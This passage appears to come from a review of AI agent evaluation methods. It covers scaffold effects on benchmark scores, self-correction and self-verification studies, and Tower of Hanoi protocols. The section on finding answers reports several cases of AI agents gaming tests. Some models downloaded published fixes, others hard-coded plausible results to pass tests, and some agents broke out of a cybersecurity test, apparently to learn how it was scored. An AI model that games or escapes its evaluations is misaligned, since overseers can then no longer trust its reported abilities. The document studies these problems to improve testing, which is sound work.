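Randomly reassigning the labels "project" and "contest" produced a contrast this strong only about three times in a thousand. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and could have divided the tasks in other ways, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 did not show the pattern and solved every contest problem in both scaffolds.

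### Why the results differ

Other comparisons found larger swings. According to Epoch AI, a research group, switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of writing game logic, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 26% to 44% of the tasks, depending on which of three scaffolds it used. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests how coding agents handle constraints, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in another scaffold, Cline, while some other models scored 10 to 14 points higher in Cline.

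Differences in tools explain part of the contrast with Liu and Han. The GAIA scaffolds reached the web in different ways, whereas a model with a command line can search, edit and test software regardless of its other tools. Liu and Han removed the editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another, and both times Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks. The choice of scaffold seems to matter less when several tools can do the same job.

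The effect of a scaffold also depends on the task. A model repairing software can usually run the program and get the same feedback in any scaffold, but in web browsing the feedback depends more on the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts. On one set of web tasks, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on a test of reproducing published research. The study also reports a ninefold difference in cost for a 2-point difference in accuracy, but that comparison changes the model as well as the scaffold.

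Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, and its examples are a generation older than most of the models in Liu and Han's study. Context length may be one reason. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), a scaffold that selects what the model sees brought large gains when the context window was tight, but made little difference on two standard benchmarks when there was plenty of room. Model strength does not fully explain the differences, however. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three scaffolds tested on the same 642 tasks scored within 2 points of each other for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but up to 7.5 points apart for Inkling. On GAIA, the strongest Claude model had the largest gap, although with reasoning switched off. Liu and Han found weak evidence that this setting matters. Switching off reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and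 slightly raised it in the other two scaffolds, but the 11-point drop represents only five of the 45 tasks.

Small samples further widen the range of published results. Liu and Han calculate that a study with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of 5 points four times out of five. They also cite ten identical reruns on SWE-bench Verified whose scores differed by as much as 6 points. When a paper reports a difference of "up to" some number of points, that number is the largest of several such noisy differences.

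Gaps of 20 points or more on hundreds of tasks are very unlikely to be due to chance, but a technical fault can cause them. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. For a capable recent model with a command line and a working connection to the benchmark, changing the scaffold probably moves a software-repair score by a few points. The effect can be much larger on web tasks, with tight context windows, or when the model and scaffold are mismatched.

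### Finding the answer instead of solving the task

Tools can also raise a score by giving the model access to the answer. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench take their tasks from bugs that have already been fixed in public software projects. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded these runs and cut off network access for the rest of the study.

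Suppose a model can solve a share p of the tasks by itself, and finds a working answer in a share q of its attempts, regardless of difficulty. Then

measured score = q + (1 − q) × p

With p = 50% and q = 71%, the score would be about 86%. The model would appear far better at repairing software than it is, and a scaffold with a good search tool would appear better than one without. GAIA has a similar weakness, because the answers to the questions Starace used are public and all three scaffolds had web access.

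Agents sometimes look up answers less often than this. Kapoor and colleagues searched agents' logs from AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, and found eight cases in which an agent had found the official answer on the data-sharing site Hugging Face or in a research paper. On two benchmarks that require code, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. Scaffolds can also leak answers. The prompt of one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark included real test tasks as worked examples, which the team noticed only after paying for the runs.

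An agent with a command line can also read the grading code if that code is on the same machine. The expected outputs may be written there in plain text, and an agent that can edit the files could change the tests. The independent evaluator METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken out of a cybersecurity test, and concluded in August 2026 that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

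Testers can close most of these routes by separating the work from the grading. Arjmandi kept the hidden tests and reference solutions out of the agents' copies of the projects, then extracted each finished repair and graded it elsewhere. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lets the agent's machine contact only the model during the work. It also disables the web search that developers build into their scaffolds, because that search can run on the developer's servers, where a block on the test machine has no effect. When a task requires the open web, testers can only block known sites, and Epoch AI points out that such a list needs constant maintenance.

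### Scores with and without a tool

Running the same model with and without a tool shows whether access to the tool changes the score, but not whether the model uses what the tool returns. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined this for six open models that can zoom in on parts of an image before answering a question about it. Across five benchmarks, zooming raised accuracy in 20 of 30 comparisons, by as much as 21.3 points, and lowered it in 7.

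The researchers then secretly replaced every zoomed section with a random section of the same image. The table gives accuracy on V*, a benchmark of questions about small details.

| Model | Without zoom | With zoom | With random sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
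| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

Replacing the image sections the tool returned made almost no difference to DeepEyes and Thyme, so their answers on V* hardly depended on those sections. Mini-o3 and the Qwen models lost the most accuracy, partly because they often detected that the image didn't match their request and kept zooming until they reached the limit on calls. Forcing them to answer at that point recovered some of the loss, but their accuracy stayed well below the level with correct sections.

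To measure the effect of a single call, Wang and colleagues read off the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. Let g be the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. The contribution of the returned image is then

visual evidence gain = g(after the requested section) − g(after a random section)

With DeepEyes, g rose by an average of 0.41 after the tool returned the requested section of the image and by 0.36 after it returned a random one. Most of the increase therefore came with calling the tool, regardless of what it returned. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the rises were 0.20 and 0.001, so the content of the image accounted for nearly all of the increase.

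Wang and colleagues also classified complete runs. In 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs on V*, either the model already strongly favoured the correct answer before its first call or no returned section moved it noticeably towards that answer. The 20.9% of runs classed as effective tool use accounted for essentially all of the 6.9-point gain. This is partly a result of the method, because a run counts as effective only if some section moved the model towards the correct answer, and such runs are bound to contain most of the improvement. The random-section test avoids this circularity. It also needs no access to the model's probabilities, so testers could apply it to commercial models whenever they control what the tool returns.

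## Self-verification and self-correction

Many scaffolds include a step in which the model checks its own work. Researchers use the names self-verification and self-correction for four procedures that give the model very different amounts of help:

| Procedure | What happens | Who or what gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | The model rereads its answer and writes a new one | The model |
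| Selection | The model accepts or rejects each of several sampled answers | The model |
| External check | A program reports errors and the model tries again | The program |
| Trained verification | Training rewards the model for judging its own answers correctly | The model, after this training |

A common external check is a unit test, which runs code on a known input and compares the output with the expected one. If a model improves its code after a failed unit test, this shows that it can use an error report, but not that it could have found the error alone.

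### When one round of revision helps

A revision prompt contains the question, the first answer and usually a critique that the model wrote in a separate call. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a prompt with instructions to fix any errors identified in the critique and otherwise keep the original logic. The second answer then replaces the first.

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers and f the chance that revision spoils a right one. Let d be the chance that the model detects a wrong answer, and r the chance that it then repairs it. A right answer survives with probability 1 − f, and a wrong one becomes right with probability d × r, so

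new accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dr

With a = 0.8, f = 0.05, d = 0.3 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.76 + 0.03 = 0.79, a loss of one point. Out of 100 answers, revision repairs 3 and spoils 4. It raises accuracy only if

dr > f × a / (1 − a)

At 80% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so a model that spoils 5% of its right answers has to repair more than 20% of its wrong ones to improve. Here it repairs only 15%. At the same rates, a model that starts at 50% would rise to 55%, one at 75% would stay there, and one at 95% would fall to 91%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives an equivalent condition and points out that at 95% accuracy, even repairing every error can't make up for spoiling more than one in 19 right answers.

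*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives a real example of this dependence on starting accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, both corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the 70B model. The 8B model still gained 25.5 percentage points in accuracy because only 17.4% of its first answers were right, while the 70B model started at 89.3% and lost 1.1 points.

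The 25.5-point gain probably isn't all error correction. The first score of 17.4% on GSM8K is very low for a model of this size, so the first call may have left too little room for written steps or produced answers the parser couldn't read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in content from changes in format, and finds that apparent self-correction in small and medium-sized models can be almost entirely format repair.

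Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Zhang tried five differently worded revision instructions with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered the average score. A neutral request lowered it least, while pushing the model harder to change its answer turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

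Zhang tried to revise only the answers that needed it by training classifiers to decide from the first response whether to ask for a revision. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% with the classifier. On Corr2Cause, however, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the classifier lost the whole gain because it left the first answers in place. These results are exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that the classifiers' test questions were separate from their training questions.

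### Stopping when the answer is right

Several 2023 papers reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on the rule for when to stop revising. After each attempt, the testing program compared the model's answer with the reference answer and asked for a revision only if the two differed. The table shows the results when the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

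| Model and benchmark | First answer | Model decides, two rounds | Reference answer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

In the revision formula, this stopping rule sets f to 0 and d to 1. The score becomes a + (1 − a)r, which can't fall below a, however badly the model judges its own work. Guessing can also raise the score on multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA has five options, so a model that is told its answer is wrong can guess among the other four, then the remaining three. Two random guesses would correct half of the errors and raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

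The published totals don't show how often GPT-4 changed a right answer to a wrong one. On 200 GSM8K problems, it fell from 191 right answers to 183 after one round of self-correction without the reference answer. Reitich notes that it could have spoiled 8 right answers and repaired no errors, spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 errors, or anything in between. The first split would be strong evidence of a real loss, while the second could easily be chance. When the program used the reference answer to decide which answers to revise, GPT-4 must have repaired exactly 4 of its 9 errors, because the program never asked it to revise a right answer.

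Huang and colleagues found two further faults in earlier comparisons. The first was that they compared methods using different numbers of responses. On GSM8K, a debate among several copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with nine responses, which beat a single response at 76.7%, but a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. The second was that the first prompt described the task's requirements less fully than the revision prompt did. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0% on a task that required sentences containing a given list of concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without self-correction and 75.1% with it.

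### Accepting and rejecting answers

In selection, the model judges sampled answers without rewriting them, and the tester keeps those it accepts. The earlier formula for imperfect automatic checks assumed that every right answer passes, but a model may reject right answers too. Let p be the share of sampled answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts (its true acceptance rate) and u the share of wrong answers that it accepts (its false acceptance rate). Accepted right answers make up p × t of all samples and accepted wrong ones (1 − p) × u, so

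accuracy of accepted answers = pt / (pt + (1 − p)u)

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) measured these rates for GPT-4. On the block-stacking puzzles of Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 40% of problems at the first attempt, accepted 84.5% of right plans and accepted 18.6% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it would therefore accept 338 right ones and 111 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted plans would be right. But it would reject more than half of all plans, including 62 right ones.

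The filter works only if the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (t > u). In graph colouring, the solver must colour each point in a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of right colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones. With 16% of first attempts right, only about 11% of the accepted colourings would be right, so discarding the rejected ones would lower accuracy.

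Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 propose a solution, judge it, criticise it and try again, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with loops in which a simple program did the judging. They used 100 problems of each kind, including Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with the familiar words replaced.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 judges | Program judges and names the first error | Program judges 15 fresh attempts |
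|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld, so the loop usually discarded a correct answer and went on to worse ones. The Game of 24 result is harder to explain, because GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct solutions and only 10% of wrong ones. The selection formula predicts that about 29% of accepted solutions would be correct, but the loop solved only 3% of the puzzles. The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be correct, but GPT-4's critiques often described errors that didn't exist and probably made later attempts worse.

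Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from having many guesses and a reliable check, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. This fits the results on three of the four tasks. The exception is Blocksworld, where accuracy was 87% when the program named the first error and 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong. A 27-point difference on 100 problems is too large to dismiss.

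Repeated checks also give each wrong answer more chances to pass. If a checker has an independent 25% chance of accepting a given wrong answer in each round, the chance that it accepts the answer at least once in five rounds is 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. By the fifth round, the models had accepted a wrong answer at least once in 76% to 98.5% of the runs that began with an error. Feeding the verdicts back to the model lowered final accuracy for five of the six, by as much as 17.2 points.

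### Reflexion and error reports

Reflexion, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, introduced, adds a memory to the retry loop:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try next.
4. The next attempt starts afresh, with up to three such notes in the prompt.

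The meaning of a Reflexion score depends on the evaluator. On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the reference answer, so a user who doesn't already know the answer couldn't run this loop. Huang and colleagues criticised the same reliance on reference answers. The accuracy of GPT-4 with ReAct rose from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. Retrying at a temperature of 0.7 without Reflexion's notes solved none of the failed questions, which suggests that the notes helped.

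For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests of its own, and the loop stopped when its program passed them, so this version needs no reference answer. It raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The model's tests were less reliable on MBPP, which explains the difference. Of the programs that passed them, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

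Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop with parts removed, on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with the full loop. With notes but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no notes, it solved 60%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

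Newer systems also gain from external checks. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated puzzles into logic programs, which a solver then ran. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% when the models could revise their programs after seeing the solver's output. Stronger reasoning models made much better use of these revisions. However, the models themselves gave the final approval, so they could still accept a wrong output.

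Even a perfect error report doesn't help a model that can't act on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gave models a tool that tests whether the web links they cite exist. After correction, 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 7.5% for the small GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano called the tool but then proposed the same dead links again, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. In the revision formula, the tool raised d almost to 1, but GPT-5-nano's r remained low.

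External feedback can also be wrong. *ExeCRE* (2026) found that two code-correction methods often reported faults in correct programs, usually because the model had written faulty tests. *ExeCRE* reduces these false alarms by discarding tests derived from unreliable reference programs.

### Detecting an error and repairing it

Accuracy before and after revision doesn't show whether a model failed to notice its errors or failed to fix them. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured these two failures separately on MalAlgoQA. For each question, the model is given a mathematics problem and an answer, which may be wrong, and must choose which of four explanations leads to that answer.

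The five main models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one, so they had some ability to detect errors, but their accuracy barely changed. This is partly because their accuracy was already high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 83% right at first, so it had almost five right answers for every wrong one. At that ratio, a model that is five times as likely to revise a wrong answer will change about as many right answers as wrong ones. On questions with a single right option, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but a wrong answer may still be wrong after it is changed.

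To test correction alone, Tao and colleagues told the models which of their answers were wrong. Guessing among the other three options would correct 33.3% of them. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%, apparently because they often repeated their first answer. Three of the five models therefore did about as well as guessing or worse, even when told which answers were wrong.

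The newer GPT-5.2 also did not improve, falling from 84.2% to 83.1%. Human participants given the same instructions improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. The instructions presented the first answer as another annotator's and asked whether they agreed with it, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes. In a separate film-review rating task, the models' revisions worsened their ratings less when the prompt told them to change a rating only after identifying a specific error.

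The strongest models of late 2026 do better, at least on one demanding test. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, asked 13 models to choose the best of four designs for a computer system using a simulator. The researchers had planted a flaw in the simulator that made its recommendation wrong in half of the problems but left it right in the other half. After choosing, each model had to review its choice and name any flaw that mattered. The table shows 5 of the 13 models, with 58 problems attempted three times each (174 attempts).

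| Model | Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 | 9 | 116 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 | 1 | 86 |

GPT-6 Astra corrected two-thirds of its errors and changed less than 1% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its score rose despite starting at 88%. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected a fifth of its errors but changed about a sixth of its right answers to wrong ones, which left its score nearly unchanged. Twelve of the 13 models improved overall, with 179 errors corrected and 50 right answers made wrong among them.

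Rethinking doesn't account for all of these repairs, because the models could also open files during the review that they had skipped before. GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at the flawed code in only 4% of its first attempts but in 80% of conversations by the end of the review, so many of its 31 repairs may have come from reading new evidence. GPT-6 Astra had looked at the code in every first attempt, so its 14 repairs are better evidence of self-correction. The review request also included a hint that a flaw might matter, and Hwang and colleagues didn't compare the review with a second independent attempt.

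On the simulator problems, the strongest model repaired the largest share of its errors. In contrast, the earlier *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model repaired 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger DeepSeek model. It suggested that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to fix.

### Training a model to check itself

Reasoning models often stop partway through a chain of thought to check a result. Developers mostly train this behaviour indirectly, by rewarding correct final answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rewarding models only for checking.

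They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of small open models. In each round, the model answered a batch of mathematics problems, and a program marked the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers then showed the model equal numbers of its right and wrong answers and rewarded it only for correctly identifying which were right. They trained other copies of the same models with the usual reward for correct solutions. In the table, solving is the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and checking is the share of correct verdicts on solutions written by a different model.

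| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to check answers made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve problems did. It also made their solutions shorter. The largest model used an average of 1,152 tokens after training to check, compared with 4,458 after training to solve. Training to check likely improved solving because judging an answer to a mathematics problem usually requires working out the problem.

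Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in its ability to check solutions. This holds for the two smaller models, but the largest gained 4.4 points in checking from training on solving and 5.0 from training on checking, so the asymmetry may shrink in larger models. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the smallest and largest models their best solving scores, 22.7% and 40.3%.

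In another experiment, GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into unfinished solutions to 1,545 problems. The model trained to check recovered from these mistakes more often than the model trained to solve, so it seems to have learned to catch errors while it works. Weighting a majority vote by its verdicts brought only small gains. On AIME 2025, for example, the score rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more problem out of 30. All this evidence comes from mathematics and from models far smaller than the leading ones.

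### Preference for one's own output

A model that checks its own answers might judge them too leniently. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. According to *Chain-of-Models* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models preferred their own text even when another model's was better.

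Self-preference is hard to separate from error. A model that treats a false statement as true will tend to write it in an answer and then accept that answer, but it would also accept the same statement from another model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore repeats four earlier experiments with an added baseline for how well the judge evaluates answers in general, and includes mathematics and programming tasks where a program can check which answer is right.

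The bias doesn't appear in every test. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, used leading models to write and grade answers, and found no strong pattern of judges failing answers from their own model family less often. GPT-4's rejection of nearly all correct colourings shows that a model can be far too strict with its own kind of output. A tester who uses self-verification should therefore measure both t and u, because neither rate can be inferred from knowing that a model is biased towards its own text.

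### When checking is easier than solving

Self-verification seems promising because many problems are harder to solve than to check. Finding a valid graph colouring may require trying a huge number of combinations, while checking one takes a single comparison per edge. Similarly, a solver in the Game of 24 has to search through possible expressions, but a checker only has to evaluate one.

Stechly and colleagues doubt that this argument applies to language models. If a model mostly retrieves patterns similar to its training text, the number of steps a problem needs in theory is a poor guide to whether the model will be better at solving or checking. GPT-4's results support their doubt. It failed at checking colourings, which a short program can do. When it checked correct Game of 24 solutions, it calculated the value as 24 in 81.6% of cases but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes calculated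 correctly and still gave the wrong verdict. A model that reliably writes out each comparison should benefit more from checking being easier than solving, though a tester can check colourings and arithmetic with a program instead.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it also depends on what the answer contains. A graph colouring contains everything needed to check it, as does a mathematical proof written for a proof checker. Checking a bare answer such as "23 yellow cars" means solving the problem again, although substituting it back into the question may expose some mistakes. A claim that no valid colouring exists can be much harder to check than a colouring. When a model recalls a fact unreliably, rereading the answer may add nothing, but a search can confirm or refute it.

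Tao and colleagues make a more general argument against revision, that rereading an answer without outside information can't reduce the model's uncertainty about the right one. This describes their measurements well, but it is too broad as a general rule, because a chain of thought also adds no outside information and still raises accuracy. Rereading can help in the same way if it makes the model carry out a calculation or comparison that it skipped the first time.

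## The Tower of Hanoi under different protocols

Researchers have tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi under many of the protocols described so far. Depending on the protocol, models from the same period either failed at about 8 disks or solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves.

The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move to the third peg, the other n − 1 disks must be on the middle peg, and afterwards they all have to move again to join it. The minimum number of moves M(n) is therefore

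M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 20 take 1,048,575.

Choosing the next move is easy with any number of disks. On every other turn, the solver moves the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the turns in between, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Adding disks therefore makes the solution much longer without making the individual moves much harder.

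As in a long chain of thought, small errors accumulate. If each move has an independent chance q of being right, the chances of a perfect solution are:

| Disks | Moves | q = 99% | q = 99.9% | q = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Nearly 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |

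A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve about 36% of puzzles with 10 disks. At 99% per move, its score would fall from 73% with 5 disks to 8% with 8, so the score can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability.

### Full move lists in one response

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked models to write the complete list of moves in one response, without tools. They mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and DeepSeek-R1, with their non-reasoning counterparts. They analysed 25 responses for each model at each puzzle size, each limited to 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out the moves and accepted any legal route to the goal, but a single illegal move made the response a failure.

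Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved nearly all the 5-disk puzzles. The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and their accuracy fell to zero with a few more. Their chains of thought grew longer as disks were added, then shortened near the size at which accuracy collapsed. Most were still far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning.

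When a model writes the whole list of moves in one response, its error rate per move seems to rise with the number of disks. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would solve only about half of the 5-disk puzzles. Claude solved far more than that, so compounding at a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results.

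The researchers also tested whether random token sampling caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero. It solved none of the 8-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% under normal sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but not accumulating mistakes, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues also put the algorithm into the prompt, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The models may already have known this famous algorithm, in which case the prompt gave them no new information. To check, the researchers repeated the test with Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides on a line, and again found no improvement.

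The second test is weaker than it looks. The pseudocode for Checkers Jumping describes a search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to find the right moves. The Hanoi pseudocode determines every move, but it calls itself recursively for the smaller stack, so the model has to keep track of all the unfinished calls. The results show that these models could not reliably execute such a procedure in text, but not whether simpler instructions would have helped.

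### A reply that began as a joke

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen later said it was a joke full of errors. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes a post in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" that many readers took seriously.

One of its objections was correct, because the first version of Apple's paper included unsolvable cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, and counted them as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, it has no solution for six or more pairs. The revised version of the paper leaves those cases out, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that most of the models already failed at three pairs, which takes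 only 11 moves. Lawsen also wrote that the models had scored zero for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, but gave no example of a model doing so.

The argument about output length was much weaker. An early version of it assumed that a model has to rewrite the growing list of moves after every move, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at 6 or 7 disks, close to where performance collapsed. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen withdrew the estimate. He also corrected an error in the number of tokens per move. At 10 tokens per move, a list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, but a list for 13 takes about 82,000. The first version of Apple's paper went up to 20 disks, so its largest puzzles were impossible under its own protocol. The revised version stops at 12. But performance collapsed before 9 disks, and a list for 9 disks needs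 only about 5,000 tokens.

Lawsen then suggested that the models chose to stop early, and cited one that cut off its list of moves to avoid making it too long. This probably explains some failures. However, stopping early doesn't make the preceding moves wrong, and Shojaee and colleagues found errors well before the end. With 10 disks, the first error typically came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves.

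The comment also changed the task, asking four models for a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" with fewer than 5,000 tokens per response, but gives no figures and concedes that there were too few trials. The program is a standard exercise for beginners, so a model can reproduce it from memory. Success shows that the model knows the algorithm and can write it as code, but the model could still fail to work out each move itself.

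### Shorter responses and outside memory

If response length is the obstacle, splitting the list of moves across several responses should remove it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and discussed the puzzle already struggled at 4 disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

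The experiment makes output length an unlikely explanation for the collapse at 8 disks, but it has limitations. It used ten trials per size, and even a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about one time in twenty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also didn't report how Gemini did with a single response. They instead compared its results with Apple's results for other models, which they read off the published graphs. Dividing the list of moves also doesn't correct errors. If the error rate per move stays the same, the chance of a perfect solution doesn't change either, and the failure at 8 disks could occur without the "structural complexity" that they blame.

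On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini did far better. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, as Shojaee and colleagues also found.

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) compared several kinds of help on the same puzzle. With a scratchpad, the model could save its position and continue in a new response, up to five times. In another condition, the model wrote pseudocode and worked through it in text. In the last, the model wrote a program and Python ran it. The table gives the number of successes in five runs for DeepSeek-R1.

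| Protocol | 3 disks | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model works through its own pseudocode | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scratchpad | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Python runs the model's program | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

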